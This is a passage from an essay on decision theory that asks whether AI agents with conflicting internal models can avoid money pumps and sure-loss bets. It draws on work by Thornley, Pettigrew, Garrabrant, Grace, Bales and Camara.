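Thornley's policy can still stop the dealer, but now the agent must refuse a trade it would prefer to make. Suppose the agent has paid $6 for its ticket and is now using its fine model, in which the ticket is worth $5. The dealer offers $5.25. Selling would leave the agent with no ticket and 75 cents less than it started with, which is worse than not buying. The policy therefore forbids the sale, even though the agent prefers $5.25 to the ticket.

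The agent can turn a conflict between its models into a gap in its preferences by counting itself as preferring one option to another only when it does so in both models. It then has no preference between waiting and cancelling. Suppose it has cancelled its order and the dealer offers to reinstate it for a fee worth 1. Accepting would leave it with 39 in the coarse model and 34 in the fine one, compared with 38 in both if it refuses, so it may accept. Cancelling again for another fee would leave it with 36 in both models. Thornley's policy forbids this because it is worse in both than the 38 the agent turned down. The agent has paid one fee, but it doesn't regard its open order as worse than what it gave up. Petersen's result now applies to these preferences, although the agent still has no single utility for a late pump.

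To do this, the agent has to evaluate each option in both models and recognize an option it has refused when that option is offered again under another description. A dealer can make that difficult. Suppose he sells the delivery agent the on-time ticket for $6, as before. He then mentions the three causes of delay and offers a $10 ticket on each. In the fine model each cause has a probability of one sixth, so the agent pays $5 for all three tickets. It has now spent $11 on four $10 tickets, and exactly one of them will pay.

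The agent never sold anything back, so no single trade looks like a return to where it began. To apply Thornley's policy, it must see that the last ticket would leave it a dollar poorer than if it had bought nothing. For that, the agent needs a list, shared by its models, of the four things that can happen to the pump and the total payout in each, but the models can assign them different probabilities.

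### Trades the agent can't foresee

Wentworth and Lorell doubt that agents will keep gaps in their preferences. They imagine that the two of them must share a pizza, and that each can veto an exchange of one topping for another. Leaving out the best and worst toppings, their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They would do better with a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they are as likely as before to end up with anchovy, but get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a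 system with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them.

The argument would apply to an agent that accepts a trade only if it is better under both of its models, since either model can then block the trade. If the agent gained by filling the gaps in its preferences, it would move toward a single set of utilities, and so toward agreement between its models.

Thornley replies that the gain comes from shortsightedness. If John and David knew that someone would later offer them pepperoni for anchovy, they could accept anchovy and then trade it for pepperoni, without any contract. Wentworth objects that real agents often don't know what trades they will be offered, so the pepperoni offer may never follow the anchovy offer.

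Thornley treats the uncertain offer as part of a lottery. Suppose the pepperoni offer will come with probability r, and John and David plan to accept it. Taking anchovy is then worth 2r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − r to David, which is always more than the 1 he gets from mushroom. To John it is worth 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r, which is more than the 2 he gets from mushroom if r is more than one half. They therefore both want the anchovy if the offer is likely enough, but if it is unlikely they disagree, and neither choice is worse for both. This seems a good answer when an agent can assign probabilities to its future offers.

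Petersen considers an agent that hasn't thought of some later choices. It may choose badly, but so may an agent with complete preferences that overlooked the same choices. If the agent discovers only new ways to reach options it already knew about, Petersen's rule doesn't fill any of the gaps in its preferences. Discovering new options can fill some of them, because the agent must avoid anything worse than what it knew it could have had. But Petersen proves that some gaps always remain, at least for transitive preferences and decisions without chance events.

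In a reply to Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that an agent that picks one acceptable plan and follows it will behave from then on as though its preferences were complete. This is a fair point about predicting the agent's behavior while it follows the plan. But an observer who knew only that the agent avoids losses couldn't predict which plan it would pick.

### A parallel in ethics

A similar problem arises in ethics when people ignore the effects of their actions that they can't assess. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this practice for donors who have no idea how a gift will affect the distant future. The donor leaves out the people for whom she can't tell which option is better and decides by the effects on everyone else.

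The difficulty is that different comparisons leave out different people. In one example, a donor has options that affect two beneficiaries. The value of each option depends on whether some event happens, and the donor has no idea how likely that is.

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 for the first person, 2 for the second | 2 and 10 |
| b | 1 and 20 | 1 and 2 |
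| c | 0 and 10 | 0 and 20 |

When she compares a with b, she can't tell which is better for the second person, so she considers only the first and prefers a. She prefers b to c for the same reason. But c is certainly better than a for the second person, and by more than it is worse for the first, so she counts both people and prefers c to a. Her preferences form a cycle, and a sequence of offers like the dean's in Gustafsson's example could lead her to pay to keep a.

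Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her choose among whole plans. First she compares plans by their effects on everyone, and discards any that she would have a definite reason to abandon. The total for c is higher than for a whether or not the event happens, so she rules out paying to keep a. Moving to b and waiting for c both remain, because she can't tell which has the higher total. She then leaves out the second person and chooses b. The method, which they adapt from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, never leads her to pay for something she could have had for free.

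But it requires her to turn down a at a small fee and take b, although she would prefer a at that fee if she compared only those two. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they give priority to the comparison that includes everyone over the one that leaves people out. They also consider allowing her to leave people out only when she would leave out the same people in every comparison. This would remove the cycle, but they think it might seem ad hoc and would limit the theory's use.

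The delivery agent could use the same method if it had a ranking that covered all its options and contained no cycles. The ranking could leave many pairs of options unranked, so the two models wouldn't have to agree fully. The agent can get such a ranking by counting only the preferences that hold in both models, as long as both models describe all the options. If each model covers only some of them, the agent's preferences can form a cycle, as the donor's do, and the agent has no broader comparison to use instead.

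### How hard the conflict is to find

So far the dealer has known everything about the agent's models. In practice he would have to discover which model it uses for each trade. Switching models at random, say by coin toss, would still be a weak defense against a patient dealer. The agent would break even on average if it traded at its own fair prices, but a dealer who sets the prices doesn't need to predict the coin. He offers to sell the on-time ticket for $5.99 until the agent happens to be using its coarse model and accepts. Then he offers to buy it back for $5.01 until the agent happens to be using its fine model and accepts. He makes 98 cents after an average of four offers. His only risk is that the pump arrives, or turns out to be late, before he has bought the ticket back.

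Finding a conflict among many models can be much harder. *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (Abramsky 2020) gives a general rule for the bets a dealer needs. If at most K statements on a list can be true together, their probabilities can't add up to more than K, because the average number of true statements can't exceed the largest possible number. The agent with three suppliers broke this rule for K = 2. Abramsky reports that whenever models match on the events they share but no single probability distribution agrees with all of them, some list of statements, possibly with repeats, breaks a rule of this kind. The dealer only has to find that list and sell the agent a ticket on each statement.

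The philosopher of physics Itamar Pitowsky showed how difficult this can be. Suppose someone gives a probability to each of n events and to each pair of events happening together. Deciding whether one joint distribution fits all these numbers is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, and most computer scientists think none exists. *Can non-local correlations be discriminated in polynomial time?* (2016) explains that Pitowsky's proof uses a puzzle already known to be hard, which is to decide, for a list of groups of three statements, whether exactly one statement in every group can be true. Any fast way of checking the probabilities would also solve this puzzle quickly.

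Even after a dealer finds a set of bets, he may be unable to check that it guarantees him a profit. According to *New Bell inequalities for the singlet state*, deciding whether a proposed limit on the probabilities fails in some case is also NP-complete. For the dealer, such a case is an outcome in which the bets lose him money.

These results protect the agent less than they seem to, because they concern the hardest cases. The dealer could find the conflict among the three suppliers by checking every group of three, which a computer can do quickly even with thousands of suppliers. *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory* (2024) notes that researchers have partial lists of the limits for some small patterns of overlap. Even a large problem is easy to check if the models overlap like the links of a chain, because by Vorob'ev's theorem they then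 fit together whenever they match on shared events. *Can non-local correlations be discriminated in polynomial time?* argues that Pitowsky's proof doesn't by itself show that the problem is hard for the pattern of overlap found in certain quantum physics experiments.

Those experiments also give a case where conflicting models do no harm. In Abramsky's example, two experimenters each choose one of two measurements, which makes four possible pairs. There are four statements, one about each pair's results. One has a probability of 1 and the other three have a probability of three quarters each, which adds up to 3.25. But no assignment of results to all four measurements makes more than three of the statements true. Quantum mechanics predicts these probabilities, so someone who uses a separate model for each pair is right to do so. A dealer can't profit from the conflict, because a loss is certain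 only if the same facts settle all the bets, and each run of the experiment settles a bet on only one pair.

Hard problems limit the agent as much as the dealer trying to exploit it. If checking whether its models fit together is too hard for the agent, it can't rely on joint modeling to remove every conflict. It may still be safe if the check is too hard for everyone else too.

### Protection against traders with limited computing power

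Scott Garrabrant and colleagues turned this kind of safety into a formal standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). They first object that de Finetti's standard is implausibly strict. A bookmaker would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every Dutch book, as the example of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests.

In logical induction, a reasoner gives prices to mathematical statements and revises them each day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. A separate process proves more statements over time, and traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster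 than a fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the idea, calls it a partial solution and notes that this definition of efficiency isn't crucial.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Each day, the program finds prices at which a combination of traders wouldn't trade, and it adds more traders to the combination over time. They admit that the program isn't efficient and that some of its good properties appear only in the long run. The criterion also sets no limit on how much the reasoner may lose before it learns, as long as the losses don't continue forever.

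This standard would rule out the delivery agent's conflict, though it would allow one that takes too long to find. Suppose a reasoner prices "the pump is late" at 40 cents and "traffic, a missed connection or a loss delays the pump" at 50 cents, and keeps those prices after learning that the two statements are equivalent. A very simple trader could buy the first and sell the second every day, gaining 10 cents each time without risk. To meet the criterion, the reasoner must bring the prices together. *Logical Induction* proves that such a reasoner's prices approach a coherent set of probabilities in the limit, so even under this standard the reasoner moves toward agreement, though the criterion doesn't specify how quickly.

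### Which defenses need agreement

Joint modeling creates agreement wherever the agent uses it. Price gaps protect the agent only if at least one set of probabilities fits between its prices in all its models. As the gaps shrink, this requirement approaches full agreement. Logical induction leads to agreement in the long run. Thornley's policy can protect an agent whose models never agree on probabilities or utilities, and so can planning by a ranking with gaps, but the agent must still recognize when two models describe the same thing. An agent whose models have no connection has to rely on refusing trades or on the dealer's ignorance.

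An agent that can translate between its models and remember what it has turned down can therefore avoid losses without maximizing expected utility. These abilities are demanding, and an agent that has them could often use them to make its models agree instead. The theorems about sure loss don't determine whether it would, because that depends on the drawbacks and benefits of agreement for the agent.

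## What happens when the agent enlarges its model

The delivery agent kept its coarse model after thinking of the three causes of delay, and the dealer made money by moving it back and forth between that model and the one that included them. Other agents start with a coarse model, notice something it leaves out, and use a larger model from then on. Their preferences before and after the change may conflict, but they never hold both sets at once.

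### Renting an Alfa

Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, describes a traveler at San Francisco airport who must choose between renting an Alfa and renting an economy car. At first he considers the expense, the pleasure of driving the Alfa, and whether his department will reimburse him, which he gives a probability of 0.4. The Alfa is worth 10 to him if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't:

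0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4.

The economy car is worth 2, so he prefers the Alfa. Then he thinks of how his department's chairman will react. The same two results are now worth only 8 and −4:

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8.

Now he prefers the economy car. His two models fail the second condition for agreement, because the original 10 wasn't an average over the chairman's possible reactions.

Loui reads Savage as assuming that a small world already takes account of everything it doesn't mention, so adding detail can't change the choice. Loui thinks such changes are "a fact of life". In his view, each model provides an argument for an act, and an argument based on more considerations can defeat one based on fewer. For example, the traveler might later wonder whether he can fool the accounting secretary, and change his mind again.

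Loui accepts that this exposes an agent to what he calls hypothetical Dutch books. The agent might commit to one act when further thought would have recommended another, and taking both would guarantee a loss. He thinks this is harmless because nobody would take the second act after committing to the first, a point for which he cites the philosopher Henry Kyburg.

### Decisions that can be reversed for a fee

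Loui's answer works if the traveler can't go back on his choice, but it works less well if the rental company lets him change cars. Suppose, with invented fees, that he has reserved the economy car and that each change costs him 0.5. In his first model, switching to the Alfa leaves him with 3.4 − 0.5 = 2.9, which is better than the 2 he gets by keeping the economy car, so he switches. Then he thinks of the chairman. Keeping the Alfa would now leave him with 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but switching back would leave him with 2 − 1 = 1. He switches back, and ends up with the car he started with after paying two fees.

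So he does have a good reason to take the second act after committing to the first, and he takes it. His trades fit the definition of a money pump. They don't require a dealer who understands him, because the company collects its fee whichever way he changes his mind.

But the company can't use the same thought to trick him again, because he won't forget the chairman. Refusing any trade that leaves him worse off than an option he has turned down wouldn't help him either, because once he has noticed the chairman, keeping the Alfa is also worse than that option. He could have avoided the loss only by thinking longer before he first switched.

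Thinking longer can also take time and money. Loui imagines phoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from the airport. Raiffa asks for all the relevant distinctions among states, and Loui protests that he has no time and asks who is paying for the call. If there is a one-in-four chance that the traveler will switch back, thinking everything through first saves him 0.25 on average, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that. An agent that sometimes pays to reverse a decision may therefore be avoiding needless losses as well as it can.

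### Rules for enlarging a model

If some changes of mind are reasonable, a defender of the coherence argument needs a rule for identifying them. Writers on the subject distinguish refinement, which splits a possibility the agent had already considered, from expansion, which adds one it had left out. The delivery agent refined its model when it split "late" into three causes. It would expand its model if it realized that the supplier might cancel the order.

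The best-known rule comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), who propose in *Reverse Bayesianism* that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. The agent scales down the old probabilities in proportion to make room for the new possibilities, which reverses ordinary learning, where it rules out possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion. If the delivery agent gives cancellation a probability of 0.1, "on time" falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and "late" from 0.4 to 0.36, so their ratio is still 3 to 2. Karni and Vierø link the agent's preferences before and after the change with an axiom that its ranking of lotteries must not depend on which acts it is considering.

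When the delivery agent only refines its model, "on time" and "late" still cover every possibility, so the rule keeps their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. The probabilities of the three causes of lateness must then add up to 0.4. This is the first condition for agreement, applied to models that the agent uses one after another. The delivery agent breaks the rule because its ratio of "on time" to "late" changes from 3:2 to 1:1.

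Dietrich proves a more general theorem, which covers changes in the list of outcomes as well as the list of states. His agent has its own lists in each context, and preferences among the acts it can describe there. He gives six axioms, which reduce to Savage's if there is only one context. Some of them link preferences across contexts. For example, if two acts have the same results whenever it doesn't rain, the agent's preference between them can't depend on whether it thinks of dry weather as one state or as 17. An agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility in every context and follows three rules as its awareness changes:

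1. The utilities of outcomes that remain on its list change only in their scale and zero point.
2. The probabilities of events that remain on its list change in proportion.
3. Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, keep the same probability in every context.

These rules allow the delivery agent's conflict. The second rule covers only events that the agent describes the same way before and after it enlarges its model. Once the agent has split "late" into causes, "late" is no longer on its list, so there is no ratio between "on time" and "late" for the rule to preserve. Ahn and Ergin's formula always satisfies this rule. Dietrich says explicitly that an agent may give one probability to an event and a different one to its parts taken together, and that its choice between the same two real options can reverse as a result.

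The rules don't guarantee a common scale either. An observer can rescale the utilities of a second context to match the first, and those of a third to match the second, and still find that the third conflicts with the first. The probabilities in the three supplier models conflicted in the same way.

Dietrich also describes a stricter agent, which he calls classical, that meets both conditions for agreement. He questions whether such an agent is plausible. If it can value an outcome as though it had thought of every detail, why hasn't it thought of the details? This is a fair question about an agent that has no idea what it is missing, but it is less troubling if the agent has relevant experience. For example, a traveler whose past extravagances had usually ended badly could value the Alfa less without thinking of the chairman.

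### Objections to the ratio rule

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't always require an agent to keep its old ratios. In one of their examples, a woman is deciding whether to see a movie at her local cinema. She doesn't know which movie is showing, but thinks it will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Then she realizes that her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. She expects easy language because she considers the owner rather simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the movie is a thriller.

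Steele and Stefánsson give no figures, but suppose that she first thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. She now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and thinks that a movie is a thriller with probability 0.7 if its language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller is then

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

The ratio of thriller to comedy has changed from 1:1 to about 1.6:1, although she has learned nothing new about the cinema. She already had most of what she needed for this inference, but she couldn't make it until she thought of language difficulty.

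A defender of the rule could say that she changes her mind in two steps, first noticing language difficulty while keeping her old ratios, then revising them when she separately learns something. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens to her that would explain the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process in two, but for a different reason. He argues that we need a theory of how agents revise their lists of possibilities before we can state a rule about ratios. Steele and Stefánsson's example seems to show that the rule isn't a universal requirement, though they still think it holds when a new possibility isn't evidence about the old ones.

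Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, gives an example closer to the delivery agent. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics gives a probability of 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. He then learns that there are two kinds of liberal and gives 1/4 to each of the four positions, so his probability that Jan is a liberal rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew thinks this can be reasonable, because the person would have given the same probabilities if he had known of all four positions from the start.

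One argument against changing the probabilities is that, judged by the old ones, no replacement is expected to do better. Pettigrew answers that this matters only to someone who still trusts the old probabilities, and that noticing a new possibility may destroy that trust. He is right that it can, but his example is weaker than the cinema example, because a different book on politics might have divided the conservatives instead.

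### Whether breaking the rules leads to a sure loss

Suppose a dealer plans to tell this person about the two kinds of liberal. The dealer first buys a ticket from him for £4 that will pay £12 if Jan is a liberal, which is a fair price at a probability of 1/3. Once the person hears about the two kinds, he thinks the ticket is worth £6 and buys it back at that price. He has lost £2, whatever Jan's politics. So an agent that breaks the ratio rule can suffer a sure loss.

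But an agent that follows the rule can also suffer a sure loss. Suppose the person has so far considered only the original three possibilities, that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. He buys a ticket on each for £1, which pays £3 if that possibility is true. The dealer then mentions that Jan might be a leftist. The person gives this a probability of 0.1 and, following Karni and Vierø, reduces each of the others from 1/3 to 0.3. Each ticket is now worth 90p to him, so he sells all three back for £2.70 and loses 30p whatever Jan's politics are.

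Pettigrew also uses the same three tickets to show that the person's original probabilities led him to accept bets that he could lose but couldn't win. If he keeps the tickets, he breaks even if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist. A dealer can offer him these bets knowing only that the list is incomplete, without predicting any change of mind. The person protects himself from further bets of this kind by enlarging his model.

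Pettigrew gives an exact condition for avoiding a sure loss when beliefs change, called the Weak Reflection Principle. Let c be the agent's present probabilities, and let r₁, …, rₙ be all the probabilities it might come to have for the propositions it already considers. Then c must be a weighted average of them:

c(X) = λ₁r₁(X) + … + λₙrₙ(X),

where the weights λ are the same for every proposition X, are never negative, and add up to 1. If no such weights exist, there are bets the agent will accept now, and others it will accept later whichever way its beliefs change, that together lose money in every state it now considers. If such weights do exist, there are no such bets.

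When only one change is possible, the weighted average is the agent's new probabilities, so its present ones must already equal them. With several possible changes, the new probabilities can differ from the present ones, as long as their weighted average equals the present ones. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that Jan is on the left or on the right. It plans to lower its probability for the left to 5/12 if it thinks of dividing the left into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if it thinks of dividing the right into social and fiscal conservatives. Pettigrew calls such a policy bizarre, but it satisfies the principle because the average of 5/12 and 7/12 is 1/2.

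The delivery agent can satisfy the principle in the same way. Its probability for "on time" is 0.6, which falls to 1/2 when the agent lists the causes of lateness. If that is the only change it could make, it violates the principle. But suppose it might instead divide "on time" into morning and afternoon, giving each a weight of 2 against 2 for "late". Then "on time" would rise to 2/3. If the agent gives the first change a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6, its expected probability for "on time" is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.6. This matches its current probability, so it satisfies the principle even though both changes break the ratio rule.

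### What the bettor has to foresee

To be sure of profiting from the agent's beliefs about Jan, a dealer must therefore predict which possibility the agent will notice next, or prompt it to notice one. A £12 ticket on the left is worth £6 to the agent now. Suppose the dealer sells it the ticket at that price. If the agent then divides the left, he can buy the ticket back for £5 and make £1. If the agent divides the right, the ticket will be worth £7 to it, and he can't buy it back at a profit.

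The agent can't have the same foresight. Pettigrew points out that anyone considering a particular new possibility has already noticed it, so nobody can plan in advance how to respond to it. At most, the agent is disposed to respond in a certain way. By Gustafsson's standard, a loss shows that the agent is irrational only if it knew the whole set-up beforehand, so losses to a dealer who relies on what it hasn't yet thought of don't show this. This excuse is weaker if the agent could have thought of the possibility but set it aside to save effort, as the traveler may have done with the chairman.

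Philosophers have raised similar doubts about sure-loss arguments in which the list of possibilities stays fixed. Bas van Fraassen used one to defend the Reflection principle, which roughly requires people to match their present probabilities to the ones they expect to have later. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) objects that the loss is certain only if the bookie has infallible access to the person's probabilities. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* adds that such arguments can mislead, since one supports Reflection despite compelling counterexamples to it. Gallow explains in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorems supporting even the standard rule for learning from evidence require substantial assumptions about what evidence might arrive.

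An observer who sees the agent change its mind only once can't tell whether it satisfies the Weak Reflection Principle. Pettigrew notes that, whatever the agent's probabilities were before and after, it could always have made some other change that would have balanced this one. Software may be easier to study because it can be copied. A dealer with a copy of the delivery agent could give it many different prompts and record what it notices and how its prices move before trading with the original. The agent's owner could run the same tests first.

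The agent can also prepare for discoveries it can't describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) model an agent with beliefs about how likely it is to discover unknown consequences. Suppose the person betting on Jan's politics had set aside a probability of 0.1 for "something else". He would have paid only 90p for each ticket, and could have sold all three at that price after the dealer mentioned leftists. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of a possibility whose content they can't specify. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, denies that this problem forces us to amend standard Bayesian theory. The person needs only the right number to protect himself against the dealer, but he has to choose it before he knows what it is for. If leftists turn out to deserve a probability of 0.2, each ticket falls to 80p and he still loses 30p on the three.

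## Whether more capable agents bring their models into agreement

The first premise of the coherence argument is that capable AI systems will avoid needless losses. Someone who holds this premise could say that the delivery agent isn't very capable. A better agent would notice that it had priced the same ticket at both $6 and $5, and would settle on one price. If capable agents deal with every conflict this way, their models will come to agree. Whether agents do this depends on how strong the pressure toward agreement is and how much effort agreement takes.

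### Pressure toward coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2021) claims that an incoherent system gives someone a reason to change it, but not that capable systems must be coherent. Her example is Assistant-Bot, a program that wants its owner to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money. It weights these goals differently in different comparisons, so it gives money away for nothing. Since it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change how it decides, and the natural change is to make the weights consistent.

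The program's owner may have the same reason to correct it. Suppose she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and her program then buys her one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Together, they could have bought one for $2 less. Grace expects competition to add to the pressure, at least for the resources a system needs to survive.

The pressure depends on the preferences a system actually has. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea and will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, some utility function could fit all the delivery agent's choices, but if the agent really cares only about pumps and money, it has paid two fees for nothing and has a reason to change.

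Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. People still choose inconsistently in Allais's problems after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although she points out that computers have done some things much faster than evolution did. AI Impacts' summary page *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only a "non-zero pressure". The argument also assumes that the system or its maker can notice the conflict, care about it and correct it. For an agent with many models, noticing may be the hardest part, since the three supplier models looked consistent when compared in pairs.

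### Losses that occur in training

Developers apply much of this pressure through training. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, expects future systems to be made less exploitable by human work, by selection among competing systems, and by AI systems that help to improve other AI systems. But training corrects a system only for losses that happen during training. Bales remarks that we might therefore expect a system to resemble an expected-utility maximizer mainly in situations like those it was trained in.

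Suppose developers train the delivery agent on simulated days of trading and score it by the money it has at the end of each day. If the dealer appears every tenth day and takes a dollar, the agent loses an average of 10 cents a day, and training may well remove the conflict he exploits. If he appears once in 10,000 days, the average loss is a hundredth of a cent a day, which is easy to miss among the normal variation in the agent's daily earnings.

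Whether a training method creates narrow bracketing or removes it also depends on which results the developers score together. Suppose they score each decision separately, by the square root of the money it brings in. An agent can then get the best average score by making the two choices that together cost the square-root agent a dollar, and training would teach it to make them. If the developers instead scored the square root of the day's total, training would discourage this pair of choices.

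### Reasons to leave some conflicts alone

Bales doubts that AI systems will avoid every possible exploitation, because the benefits of doing so are smaller than they look. An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone exploits it. To exploit an agent's preferences about a rare mineral, for example, someone must know those preferences, want to exploit them and have some of the mineral to trade. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose to fraud, threats or better-informed traders. Developers might protect an agent better by teaching it about finance than by removing its last inconsistencies.

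Bales recognizes that ordinary events can also lead an agent through a losing sequence of choices, without an exploiter. He thinks this justifies protection only against losses that are likely to arise naturally. This exception is large for agents with several models, because narrow bracketing can cause losses even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent.

He also points to successful institutions with inconsistent preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the three form a company board that decides by majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each member's own preferences could be consistent. Companies compete fiercely, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. Bales infers that the inconsistency does little harm or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Alternatively,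 boards may rarely reopen decisions they have made, which would protect them in much the same way as Thornley's policy protects an agent.

Greater intelligence might even produce more conflict. Bales cites the observation that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than people do. One explanation is that an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences, which can conflict in more ways. He doesn't consider this decisive, but it fits the delivery agent, whose trouble began when it became able to list the causes of lateness.

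An incoherent agent may also have reasons not to become coherent. If an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it might design a successor that prefers A to C, which removes the cycle. That successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original system would regard as paying to be worse off. Similarly, while the delivery agent is using its coarse model, it would expect a successor with only the fine model to cancel orders worth keeping. Grace leaves open whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

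Bales ends with a weaker premise, which seems right. He expects pressure to make AI systems less exploitable, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

Another of his reasons is that choosing as an expected-utility maximizer would takes too much computation if the agent describes the world in enough detail, but becomes manageable if the description is coarse enough. A coarse description solves this problem within one model, but the models can still conflict if the agent uses a different description for each decision.

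Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a broader objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that many of the problems people face are too hard to solve optimally, so we should model people as "resource-rational", meaning that they make good use of limited time and thought. They deny that rationality requires an agent's preferences to be coherent overall, and suggest that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent locally but fit no single utility function. Their argument doesn't establish that training and competition will favor such systems. A problem that is too hard for a person may also be easy for a machine, so the objection is stronger if some of these problems remain hard for any computer.

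### An investor with many assets

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, shows that some of it does, given a standard conjecture in computer science. He considers someone who faces many decisions at once and can choose freely in each, and he calls the whole collection a product menu. If there are 100 decisions with two options each, the menu lists only 200 options, but they combine in more than 10³⁰ ways. The results can also be related, because one event may affect several of them.

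Camara calls a way of choosing *tractable* if a computer program can carry it out in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description. Logical induction sets the same kind of limit for traders. The standard is generous, since for n decisions it would allow n¹⁰⁰ steps, though not 2ⁿ. He calls choices *rational* if they maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function of the whole list of results, x₁, …, xₙ.

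His first theorem is about agents who don't care which decision a result comes from, as an investor may not care which asset a dollar comes from. It assumes that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that for some problems there is a quick way to check a solution but no quick way to find one in every case. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88 percent of theoretical computer scientists believed this. If they are right, such an agent's choices can be both rational and tractable only if its utility function has the form

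u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

An agent with this utility function can make each decision separately and lose nothing, so it chooses exactly as a narrow bracketer does. Camara also proves the converse for product menus, that the agent's choices are tractable if f is quick to calculate.

An investor who cares only about total income has a utility function g(x₁ + … + xₙ). This has the required form, a sum of separate terms for each asset, only if g is a straight line. If g is a square root, for example, a dollar from the second asset adds 1 to the investor's utility when the first asset pays nothing, but only √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 when the first asset also pays a dollar. With separate terms, it would add the same amount in both cases. The investor must therefore care only about average income, not risk. Otherwise, no program can quickly find his best choices in every product menu.

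To see why, imagine an investor who has to repay a $1 million loan and has no use for income beyond that. His utility is his total income in millions of dollars, capped at 1. For each of three companies, he must buy either the shares or the bonds. Four scenarios are equally likely, and each investment pays $1 million in the scenarios where the table lists it and nothing in the others.

| Scenario | Investments that pay |
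|---|---|
| Boom | A's shares, B's shares |
| Inflation | A's bonds, C's shares |
| Recession | B's bonds, C's bonds |
| Strike | A's bonds, B's bonds |

If he considers each company separately, he buys A's bonds and B's bonds, because each pays in two scenarios while the shares pay in only one. C's shares and bonds are equally good. Whichever he buys, he can't repay the loan in a boom, so his chance of repaying it is 75 percent. But if he buys A's shares, B's bonds and C's shares, he can repay it in every scenario. (His average income is then $1 million instead of $1.25 million, so the narrow choices would have been right for someone who cared only about the average.)

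With three companies, he can check all eight combinations, but with 300 there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so he needs a shortcut. Choosing the best combination is a logic puzzle. Either of two purchases satisfies each row of the table (in the first row, buying A's shares or buying B's), and he has to satisfy as many rows as he can. Computer scientists call this puzzle MAX 2-SAT and have proved that no program can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP. We can quickly turn any such puzzle into an investment table, so a program that always found the best investments quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

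Camara uses this construction for an agent who values only the largest result, like someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. It also works for the investor with a loan. Camara uses more elaborate versions to extend the proof to every utility function that ignores where results come from but isn't a sum of separate terms.

An investor who dislikes risk to his total income could satisfy the axioms quickly by maximizing a sum of separate terms, such as √x₁ + … + √xₙ. One utility function would then fit all his choices, so his models would agree in the formal sense. But that function wouldn't describe what he wants. Vorjohann's narrow bracketer has the same mismatch.

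### Planning around a few central decisions

Many decisions aren't interchangeable in this way. Camara imagines someone who must choose where to live and what to buy. Gasoline is more useful in Los Angeles and snow boots in Chicago, but once she knows the city, she can consider each purchase separately. She can therefore plan her purchases for each city, then choose a city. With ten cities, 50 products and two options for each product, she has to evaluate 1,000 options and then compare ten plans. If she checked every combination, she would have to consider more than 10¹⁶.

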